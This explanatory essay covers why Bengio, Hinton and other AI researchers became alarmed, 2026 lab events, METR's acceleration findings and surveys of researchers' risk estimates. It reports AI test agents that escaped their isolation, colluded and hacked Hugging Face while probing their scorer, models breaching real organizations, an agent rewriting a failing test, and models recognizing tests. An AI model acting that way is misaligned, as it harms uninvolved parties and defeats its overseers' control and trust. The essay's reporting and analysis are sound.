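Bengio had thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. He expected society to benefit greatly long before then, and he doubted that anyone could design safety measures for systems that didn't exist yet. In 2019 he read a draft of *Human Compatible*, in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell warns of capable machines whose goals differ from people's. Bengio understood the argument but still felt good about his own work, "somehow looking the other way", as he later put it.

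When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Yoshua Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two its abilities impressed him more than its failures reassured him. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was visibly better at reasoning, although he thought it likely that OpenAI had changed little except the amount of computing power, training and data. His own papers had argued that deliberate reasoning would need some missing ingredient, and he had spent over two years on a method that might supply it. If scale was already improving reasoning, and his method might supply what was still missing, human-level AI could not be centuries away. His new estimate was 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. Hinton's Cambridge talk persuaded him that machines would not stay at the human level for long, because a system using only the principles of human intelligence would also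 have the advantages of digital hardware.

By the time of that talk, Bengio had already signed an open letter that called for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He also revisited the arguments about safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make AI agents controllable, though researchers, including him, were racing to build them. He set out his reasoning in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, a dialogue with a questioner who believes there is no need to worry. Because nobody knows how likely each step toward catastrophe is, he suggested averaging over the estimates that experts in several fields would give.

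He also had a grandchild, then 20 months old. In a later talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said that he hadn't taken the arguments seriously until he thought about his children and grandchild, who might not have a life in 10 or 20 years. He said love, not fear, made him change course. By Bengio's account, he had known the arguments for years but avoided engaging with them, because accepting them would have meant doubting the worth of his own work. Thinking about his family made them harder to avoid.

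Bengio found the doubt painful. In TIME's *Yoshua Bengio*, he compared it to thinking you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been building a bomb. A BBC headline said he felt "lost" over his life's work, but he denies having said so. He thinks researchers naturally look for reassuring arguments to avoid the pain of such doubt. He had a strong motive to resist changing his mind, which is some reason to take the change seriously. But someone who has taken a public stand also has a motive to defend it, and Bengio admits biases may still affect his thinking.

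### Evidence of danger and grief about status

The three men's accounts mix four causes of their change from calm to fear: failed forecasts, systems their makers cannot explain, competition that no single researcher can stop, and the loss of a belief in human uniqueness. Not all of these causes are relevant to whether AI is dangerous.

Failed forecasts changed the minds of Bengio, Hinton and Hofstadter, and all three came to talk of AI that might be smarter than people in five to twenty years. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts would be, because Bengio drew on Hinton's talk and Hofstadter mentioned an interview with Hinton in his own. Their confidence in the range also differed widely. Bengio gave it 90%, Hinton gave it 50% in *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), recorded in Stockholm that December, and Hofstadter said he had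 no way of knowing.

A failed forecast about AI progress is evidence about timing, and it makes AI seem more dangerous only to someone who already thinks that machines more capable than people would be hard to control. It is also evidence that the forecaster's judgement is unreliable, and a researcher who once expected progress to take decades too long could now be making the opposite mistake. Hinton and Bengio's shock was still reasonable, because they had postponed the question of control while such machines seemed far off, and neither had an answer ready.

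The makers' inability to explain their systems bears more directly on whether people can control them. In the Stockholm interview, Hinton explained that people write the program that tells a network how to learn, but the network extracts its structure from the data, so nobody has programmed the result. Samuel's reassurance in 1960 had depended on people writing the rules. Hinton still called people crazy if they were sure that machines will take over, or sure that everything will be fine.

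Hinton even saw an advantage in digital systems. Researchers can freeze a model's weights and measure its bias, whereas people behave differently when they realize someone is measuring them. This advantage has shrunk now that models regularly recognize tests too.

Competition threatens control over development. Hinton told Lazarus that Google had kept its chatbots unreleased for a long time, but had no choice once OpenAI gave ChatGPT to Microsoft. He also saw no chance of a pause, because he thought China would carry on if Western companies stopped. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton thought it might be rational to stop but naive to expect it. If he is right, people who recognize a danger may still be unable to act on it, which is itself a reason for alarm. The argument can also serve as an excuse for anyone who helped to build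 the technology. Hinton knew this, and said it was "the standard excuse" to think that somebody else would have done it.

He was less gloomy about rival countries facing a shared danger. An AI takeover would be bad for all of them, he said, so they ought to be able to cooperate against it. In the interview on the night of his Nobel Prize, he praised the biologists who had met at Asilomar and agreed on how to handle the dangers of their research. He expected that AI researchers would find it much harder to reach such an agreement, because AI has so many more practical uses.

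Losing the belief that humans are unique mattered most to Hofstadter. Bengio had spent his career on the hypothesis that a few simple principles might explain intelligence, so he had hoped for what Hofstadter dreaded. When language models seemed to support it, Bengio grieved over his part in the work rather than, like Hofstadter, over the human mind. Hinton seems to fall between them. According to *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, a blog's summary of a podcast, he described AI as a third great humbling of humanity, after Copernicus removed the Earth from the centre of the universe and Darwin showed that people are animals.

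If somebody proved that AI systems would always do what people intended, Bengio would lose much of his reason for fear, though he would still worry about people using them for harm. Hofstadter would still feel diminished, because an obedient machine that composed like Chopin would trouble him as much as a rebellious one. That part of his distress is grief about status, and it shouldn't count as evidence of danger. The observation behind it could count, because if minds are simpler to build than people thought, very capable machines will probably arrive sooner.

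### What they have said since

By the end of 2024 Hinton's main regret was that he had not worried sooner. His forecast had barely changed. He joked in Stockholm that his estimate of five to twenty years was a year old, so it must now be four to nineteen. In his *Banquet speech* (2024) he said that nobody knew whether people could stay in control, and that companies seeking short-term profits would not put safety first. In June 2025, in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* (2025), he was still asking whether digital intelligence would replace biological intelligence. He briefed Congress in 2026.

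Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that Hinton put the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years at 20%. In 2023 he had at first refused to give Lazarus a figure. When pressed, he said 50%, reasoning that someone who understands very little about two alternatives should call them equally likely. That number reflected his ignorance, so the lower one isn't evidence that he has grown calmer. Hinton has nevertheless found some hope in the relationship between a mother and baby, the one good example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

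Hofstadter offered no remedy in 2023. When asked what people could learn from the discovery of fire, he suggested caution, but added that they might already have set the forest alight.

Bengio has gone furthest in turning his fear into a programme of research. In April 2025 he gave a TED talk with "safer path" in its title, which began with his small son learning to read from letter blocks (Bengio, 2025, *Transcript of The Catastrophic Risks of AI*). He proposes starting with AI that is not an agent, which would help people to understand the world without pursuing goals in it, and perhaps using that as a basis for building safe agents later. This is a change of direction for Bengio, who had spent years trying to give neural networks the power to reason. He still worries, and Nature's *It keeps me awake at night* takes its title from an interview with him about AI's threat to humanity.

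His plan addresses the discovery that frightened him most, that nobody knows how to make an agent controllable, but it does less about competition. Companies build agents because customers want work done, and a company that offered only a system that explains things would have to persuade them to do the work themselves.

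## Why did the alarm grow inside AI laboratories in 2026?

The alarm grew because AI laboratories lost track of some of their own agents in the summer of 2026, and because evidence emerged in the autumn that AI was speeding up its own development. Staff who had worried in private also began to say so in public. Some of these developments support the alarm better than others. Nobody seriously disputes that the agents broke into other organizations' computers, but people who study AI progress disagree about whether its speed has nearly doubled or hardly changed.

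### Agents that left their tests

From 11 to 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data online. Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days after it ended, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. As far as METR could tell, they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. At the end of July, the Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April.

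The magazine Mother Jones treats the July attack as a prominent case of models putting a good score ahead of what their designers wanted. The payroll agent that rewrote a failing test had the same fault, but the July attack harmed a company that had no part in the testing. For more than a week, apparently nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack, and this delay is perhaps more worrying than the attack. Wiener had warned in 1960 that an off switch is useless unless somebody knows when to press it. OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it found out, so the attack was not a loss of control in the narrow sense that Bengio and colleagues use.

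The attack changed what people at OpenAI worked on. The company paused some of its training, and it later reported that the documented weeks its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. Growth picked up significantly after the attack. Some of it came from new hires, but existing researchers also moved over from other work, which is better evidence of changed minds than online posts would be.

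### A resignation in September

In early September attention turned to how much of the laboratories' own research the agents were doing. OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. In June its agents still worked fewer hours than its human researchers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). By the time of the announcement they were logging 3.1 eight-hour days for each one that a person worked. Agents rarely did high-level planning, and an hour of an agent's time may be worth far less than an hour of a researcher's. But OpenAI said that it didn't know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely.

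On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had been at Anthropic for four months and had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". His warning that AI could end humanity had 142 million views on X within about two days. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, say that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others had told them similar things for years, but that Coxon's tone and timing provoked a strong reaction. Anthropic's head of alignment science, who kept his job, then publicly agreed that AI could kill humanity, and put the chance of this in the next decade at over 10%.

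Coxon told the BBC that his former colleagues were frightened too. Some were thinking of buying rural property in case society became unstable, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026). He thought the worst case might be two years away, and that swarms of bots might hijack parts of the internet within six months to a year. Most researchers still hoped AI would help cure diseases, and feared only that something terrible would happen first.

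Coxon's account is better evidence about his colleagues than about AI, because he had worked beside them and could see whether they were afraid. Someone who spends money on a house in the country, rather than just predicting danger, presumably believes in it, but the people Coxon described were only considering buying one.

Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, compared asking Coxon about extinction to asking an air-conditioning technician about climate change. Delangue's company had been the target in July, and he later offered to help with the measures Amodei was proposing. His comparison is fair about Coxon's seniority, but it doesn't apply to the head of alignment science, whose job is to study this problem. Jensen Huang of Nvidia also dismissed Coxon's warnings, and had previously called claims that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense". Huang sells the chips that the laboratories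 run on and would lose from a slowdown, which is a reason to check his arguments but not to reject them.

According to VandeHei and Allen, the companies were panicking about public hostility and about politicians who might stop them. That is hard to reconcile with critics' suspicion that the laboratories were using fear as marketing. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a researcher resigning in fear of its products seems unlikely to have helped the sale.

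VandeHei and Allen offer a simpler explanation for why insiders are more alarmed than everyone else. An ordinary manager uses AI to search and polish emails, and wonders why others are worried. An Anthropic data scientist works all day with models the public won't see for weeks, then spends nights and weekends discussing them with people who do the same. The data scientist is better informed than the manager but hears less disagreement.

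More eminent people than Coxon soon voiced alarm too. Amodei called for slower progress on 12 September, and Hinton briefed Congress that month. On 28 September Hinton and Bengio joined Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and others in a paper on a possible intelligence explosion. Hinton had left Google three years earlier, but Pachocki and Clark were still helping to run laboratories. The Financial Times has also reported stress and burnout among laboratory staff and at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. Burnout is weak evidence of danger, since a race between companies could exhaust staff even if they did not fear AI.

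### What METR found at Anthropic

On 5 November METR published the evidence that influenced the debate most. Its staff had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, where they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measures progress mainly with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the company had made about two years of progress at its old pace in one year.

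The result depends on the method of calculation. METR got between 1.1 and 2.9 under other reasonable choices, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. The result also depends on three models that outsiders cannot test. Anthropic finished training them between July and October, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists them under the code names Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic's earlier figure, without the newest models, was 1.7.

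METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, but thought other causes had probably played a large role when the speed-up began in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. At Anthropic, AI still mostly assisted researchers and rarely contributed entirely on its own.

The staff's own estimates were far higher. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported a few months earlier with an older model. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because a speedup for one person differs from a speedup for the whole company. If AI makes half of a project 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast, because the unchanged half now takes up nearly all the time.

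In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already found that a staff survey was little help in judging the overall risk, because of its sample size and framing, among other problems. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, looked at code output instead. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and he inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. This holds only if a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be, which is doubtful when a machine can write it with little effort, and some of his colleagues disagreed with him.

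If the pace of progress stayed doubled, developments that people had expected in ten years would arrive in five. An intelligence explosion needs the pace to keep rising, which was the doubtful step in Good's argument. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the project, and it wasn't confident in the latest one.

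Outsiders cannot check this part of the work, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that disclosing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would help others go faster, increasing the danger. The argument is reasonable, but it means the public has to trust METR's judgement on a very large question, which METR itself said was far from ideal.

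Anthropic had also told the public less than it knew. In its public risk report in August, it wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below twofold and the company considered a higher figure plausible. One of its leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. A reader of the public version could easily have assumed a much lower figure.

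The report alarmed people largely because it contradicted careful forecasters. Zvi was not surprised, but he notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Ajeya Cotra of METR took the findings to mean that Anthropic had already passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

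### OpenAI's smaller figure

On 18 November OpenAI reported in its own update that its frontier models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the same index. Epoch AI's estimate was 14 points a year since late 2024. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, gives both figures. OpenAI's rate was about 17% higher, a much smaller difference than Anthropic's near doubling.

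| | METR on Anthropic | OpenAI on itself |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Anthropic's version of the Epoch index | OpenAI's version of the Epoch index |
| Recent period | Since October 2025 | Since August 2025 |
| Comparison | Anthropic's own earlier pace | Epoch AI's trend since late 2024 |
| Recent pace relative to comparison | 1.9 times | About 1.2 times |

Much of the difference arises because Anthropic had been behind on the index, and a company that is catching up must improve faster than the leaders for a while. Suppose the best models gain 14 points a year, and a company that has stayed seven points behind them draws level in twelve months. It gains 21 points that year, one and a half times its old rate, although the frontier has moved no faster than before. When Anthropic's scores jumped in the spring, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gave catching up and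 an unusually large increase in training compute as possible explanations. Naam thinks that much of Anthropic's acceleration was catching up, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

METR's figure of 1.4 for models from all developers fits this explanation, since it is closer to OpenAI's result. METR also suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Anthropic may also actually be getting more research out of its models than OpenAI does. Outsiders cannot tell how much each explanation contributes because the data is redacted. A modest acceleration across the frontier as a whole is a safer conclusion than a doubling.

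OpenAI's staff nonetheless valued their agents highly. In October the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of them a day at list prices. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) describes a small poll in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024. But the agents' success rate ranged from 79% when monitoring training runs to 25% when writing the code that serves models to users, and researchers complained of sloppy output that needed close checking. OpenAI also warned that part of the apparent improvement might reflect which tasks people chose to give the agents.

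Humans still supplied nearly all the ideas. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For its successor in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with an agent, and one researcher credited the agent with key insights. Another had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

Both indices lean towards tasks that a computer can mark. Using OpenAI's and Google's records of real work, Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates from benchmark scores were more than 30 times as long. His OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools, but even with a large error in that adjustment, the benchmark estimates would still be much longer.

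### The most alarmed

The warnings after METR's report were much more urgent than those of previous years. Mother Jones collected several. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the well-known scenario *AI 2027*, wrote that the intelligence explosion would apparently happen in 2027 after all, and that he was "scared, sad, and angry". Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" that in six months there would be a disaster with very many deaths or an overthrow of the government. Cotra said some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, and she expected systems produced by such a feedback loop to be able to overpower humanity easily in a conflict.

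Such short timelines are unusual even among people who fear an AI takeover. Most of them think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months. McCandlish, who had access to everything Anthropic had redacted, said only that AI was speeding up research and that "it's hard to say exactly how much". Cotra, who used the word "naively", was describing what follows if a trend simply continues, and she also said that the debate urgently needed far more and better evidence.

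The most alarmed people form a small, connected group. Cotra and Christiano are married. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. One co-author of its Anthropic report received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, but it needs their permission for any access.

Because of these ties, three warnings from the circle shouldn't count as three independent findings. People who read the same documents and talk to one another every week may make the same mistake. People also tend to join safety organizations because they are already worried, so their worry is weaker evidence than the same worry in someone hired to sell the product. But the ties don't show that the circle is wrong, and some of them would push METR toward understating the danger, since an organization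 that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to soften bad news. METR's result is also more credible because the team had expected to find less.

### Pachocki's curve

Pachocki, who is outside that circle, called recent progress "surprisingly slow" at a product launch in April, though he also promised extremely significant improvements in the medium term, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. In late November he published figures that OpenAI had kept private and warned that AI-driven research might bring an avalanche of basic advances "as soon as 2027".

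Pachocki's figures are for log-perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen. Lower is better. If the logarithms are natural, a score of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct next token a probability of about 37% on a geometric average, and 0.76 means about 47%. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's model could hold a fluent conversation at 0.99 and, after an upgrade to a model at about 0.76, began to answer long-standing questions in mathematics, one after another. Nobody had known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki expects more abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, and says that OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

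Log-perplexity fell much more steeply in 2026, while OpenAI's score on the capabilities index rose only a little faster than the old trend. The two measures can diverge because log-perplexity covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that log-perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved greatly through later training. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, suspects that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that its test set is small. OpenAI attributes the steep fall mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation.

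If that is right, the curve is poor evidence that AI has begun to improve itself in a runaway loop. It is still a reason for alarm about control, because surprising abilities are dangerous whatever produces them. Pachocki expects current methods of checking alignment to work less well as models become more aware of being tested. He wrote that AI will probably help with that work too, but probably not fast enough to keep up with pretraining.

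## How many AI researchers are alarmed, and why do they disagree?

About half of the AI researchers in the latest large survey put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly lasting loss of human power, at 10% or more. But when another team asked researchers what worried them most about AI, only about 3% named a catastrophe of this kind. The two results are compatible because a person can give a disaster a 10% chance and still worry more about something that is already happening. Both teams collected their answers in 2024, well before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the figures don't reflect the alarm of 2026.

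### The main surveys

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that first surveyed AI researchers in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers the October 2023 survey, which drew replies from 2,778 people who had published at one of five leading conferences or in one leading journal. Each saw only some of the questions, and the 1,321 who received the most general question about extinction gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. The median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio.

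University College London (UCL) surveyed researchers in the summer of 2024 and let them name their main worry in their own words. The team first published the survey as *Visions, values, voices* (2025), and *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses the answers. In February 2026, 59 leaders in AI safety gave their own estimates before a meeting on existential risk. That May and June, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts about a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives separate answers for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030.

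| Survey | Date | Who answered | What they were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,778 published AI researchers, of whom 1,321 got this question | Chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| UCL (O’Donovan and colleagues) | June–July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers, of whom 3,718 answered this question | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3.4% named existential risk |
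| AI Impacts, next round (Portfolio) | December 2024 | 1,580 published AI researchers | Same question as in 2023 | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | 59 people invited to a meeting on existential risk | Chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | A standing panel of AI experts | Chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

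These percentages measure different things. AI Impacts counts a permanent loss of human power even if everyone survives, but the Forecasting Research Institute requires mass deaths. The institute's panel also shows how much the risk depends on AI's capabilities. In its slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in its rapid one AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. Two panellists could agree on how dangerous AI would be in each scenario and still give very different overall estimates, because they expect different scenarios.

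### Medians and means

The median and the mean can give very different impressions of the same answers. Suppose ten researchers put the risk at 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%. The median, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, is 5%. The mean is 16.4%, because the two highest answers make up 120 of the 164 points in the total. One newspaper could accurately report that the typical researcher sees a risk of 1 in 20, and another that researchers on average see a risk of about 1 in 6.

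Medians can also jump because people tend to answer in round numbers. If the two researchers who answered 5% had said 10%, the median would have doubled, but the mean would have risen only to 17.4%. Something similar seems to have happened between 2023 and 2024, when the median for the general question doubled from 5% to 10%. Across all versions of the question, the share of researchers who answered 10% or more rose only from about 47% to 51%.

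The median better describes a typical researcher. The mean may be more useful for acting on the judgement of the whole profession, because it gives some weight to a worried minority who may be right. Bengio's suggestion of averaging experts' estimates would have this effect. But the mean also gives weight to anyone who enters 100% carelessly or to make a point.

The researchers are far apart, which neither number shows. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that in the 2024 round a quarter of them answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything, which goes a little too far. In 2023, 70% thought society should give AI safety research more priority than it does, up from 49% in 2016, even though many of that 70% must have disagreed about the odds.

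*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that the 2023 answers ranged from 0% to 100%. For that study, researchers asked 241 language models from 33 developers the same question. The models learned from text written by people, probably including reports of these surveys, so their answers are not an independent second opinion.

### How wording changes the answers

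AI Impacts asked researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similar disempowerment. Each researcher got one of three versions of the question at random. Of those asked about future AI advances in general, 47% put the chance at 10% or more. The share was 51% among those asked about human inability to control AI causing this outcome, and 41% among those asked about AI advances causing it within the next 100 years.

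Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. People might also use an obedient system to design a virus. The question about losing control therefore describes a narrower event than the general question, so respondents should have given it a lower probability. Their answers were slightly higher, though the gap is small enough to be chance. Perhaps the answers weren't lower because naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine.

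The format of the question also affects the answers. Grace and colleagues asked everyone to assume that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9%, well below the 16.2% for the general extinction question. Assuming such capable machines should make disaster more likely, so presumably people gave it a smaller share because they had to leave room for four other outcomes.

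On this question, concern fell in 2023, the year Hinton and Bengio became afraid. The mean probability researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes dropped from 14% in 2022 to 9%, although they now expected the machines 13 years sooner. ChatGPT evidently didn't alarm the average author of a conference paper as it did Bengio. Part of the change could come from AI Impacts surveying six venues instead of two, but researchers from the original two answered much like everyone else.

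Forecasts of timing are even more sensitive to wording. In the 2024 round, researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2098. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and nobody has a good explanation for the 56-year gap.

Wording had its most extreme effect in a different survey, which Grace and colleagues discuss as a warning about their own. Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in two ways. One group first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than the other group's.

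If AI researchers are equally suggestible, their 5% might stand for a much smaller probability. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answers this and other criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She argues that someone who means one in a million and feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Researchers who have thought a lot about the subject have presumably come across other small probabilities, yet their estimates are similar to everyone else's or somewhat higher. This is a good reply to the suggestion that researchers meant a number much smaller than 5%, but it doesn't make 5% a better estimate than 1%. Grace herself calls the numbers rough guesses, and some critics doubt that anyone knows enough to guess at all.

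Survey organizers can also mislead readers by rewording a question when they report the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of the panellists would say, in 2030, that AI had followed a rapid path. The average expert said 23%, which the institute first reported as if it were the probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected its report after a blogger called titotal objected, according to a discussion under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

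### Who answers

Most researchers invited to these surveys don't respond. AI Impacts got replies from 15% of the people it contacted in 2023 and 10% in 2024. O’Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The 4,260 people in their analysis are about 4% of the 99,516 they invited. If worried researchers are more likely to respond, the surveys will overstate the alarm among researchers.

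Grace thinks this bias is small in the AI Impacts survey. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and respondents received about $50, which gave unconcerned researchers a reason to take part. About 95% of those who answered any questions reached the end, so few people can have quit because the extinction questions annoyed them. Even if everyone who quit was among the least worried, the median would still have been 5%. Some groups replied less often than others, but this would not always have exaggerated the level of worry. For example, people who had taken their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to take part, and those who did were more worried.

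Her best evidence comes from researchers who said they had given little or very little thought to the social impact of machines smarter than people. Their median was also 5%, so safety campaigners can't be the reason for the headline figure. But this also makes the figure less impressive as expert judgement, because people who had barely considered the question gave much the same answer as everyone else.

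Selection matters far more among the 59 safety leaders. People invited to a meeting on existential risk already think the subject is important, and the published results cover only those who agreed to share their answers. Their median of 25% is informative about what people in that field believe, but nearly useless as an estimate of what AI researchers in general believe. Even within this group, answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and one respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

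Portfolio reports that the AI Impacts team thinks its surveys probably underrepresent researchers at the companies building frontier models, because those companies now publish much less at the conferences from which it draws its sample. Evidence of these researchers' views comes mostly from interviews. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that campaigns about AI risk, filmed current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic after Coxon's resignation. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of DeepMind at 10% or more. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and it admits that members of safety teams are overrepresented. The interviews show that some insiders are very worried, but they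 can't be used to estimate how many.

Broader recruitment doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on 272 experts from 37 countries, but it defines an expert as someone with substantial knowledge or experience of AI's harms. People who think the harms are minor have less reason to acquire either.

Opinion seems to have shifted in the autumn of 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, when AI Impacts asked which pace would make researchers most optimistic about humanity's future, only 35% chose a slower one. The questions differ, so the size of the change is uncertain. Some recent polls are also very small. Cybernews, a technology news site, questioned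 103 researchers in October, so its percentages could be wrong by about ten points even if the sample were random.

### Worries that researchers raise themselves

O'Donovan and colleagues have a more basic objection to the AI Impacts survey than its response rate. They think that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as prophets, hides their uncertainty, and leaves no room for anyone who sees the risks differently. So they asked an open question and sorted the answers into categories by hand. Malicious use was the most common (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk was well down the list at 3.4%.

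The 3.4% figure somewhat understates the worry about control. The team counted "alignment and control" separately, at 4.0%, along with a lack of human oversight in decisions (1.9%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Because one answer could fall into up to three categories, these four together cover at most about 10% of the researchers, still a small minority. Nearly 25% mentioned people using AI maliciously, wrongly, too much or uncritically.

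*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, by Karanam of the UCL team, answers its own question with "Our survey suggests not." This doesn't follow from the result. A researcher who sees a 10% chance of human extinction and is certain that fake videos are already corrupting elections might well name the videos. AI Impacts' respondents had similar priorities in 2023. Of the eleven scenarios they were given, false information came top, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

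In the UCL survey, 87% of researchers thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. In 2023, 68% of AI Impacts' respondents thought that machines able to do every task were more likely to be good than bad for humanity, but nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Of those asked, 55% said that other people's concerns about AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research. A typical AI researcher in 2023 or 2024 was therefore hopeful, and worried mainly about misinformation and misuse. This researcher was inclined to think the public had the wrong idea about AI, but would not rule out humans losing power.

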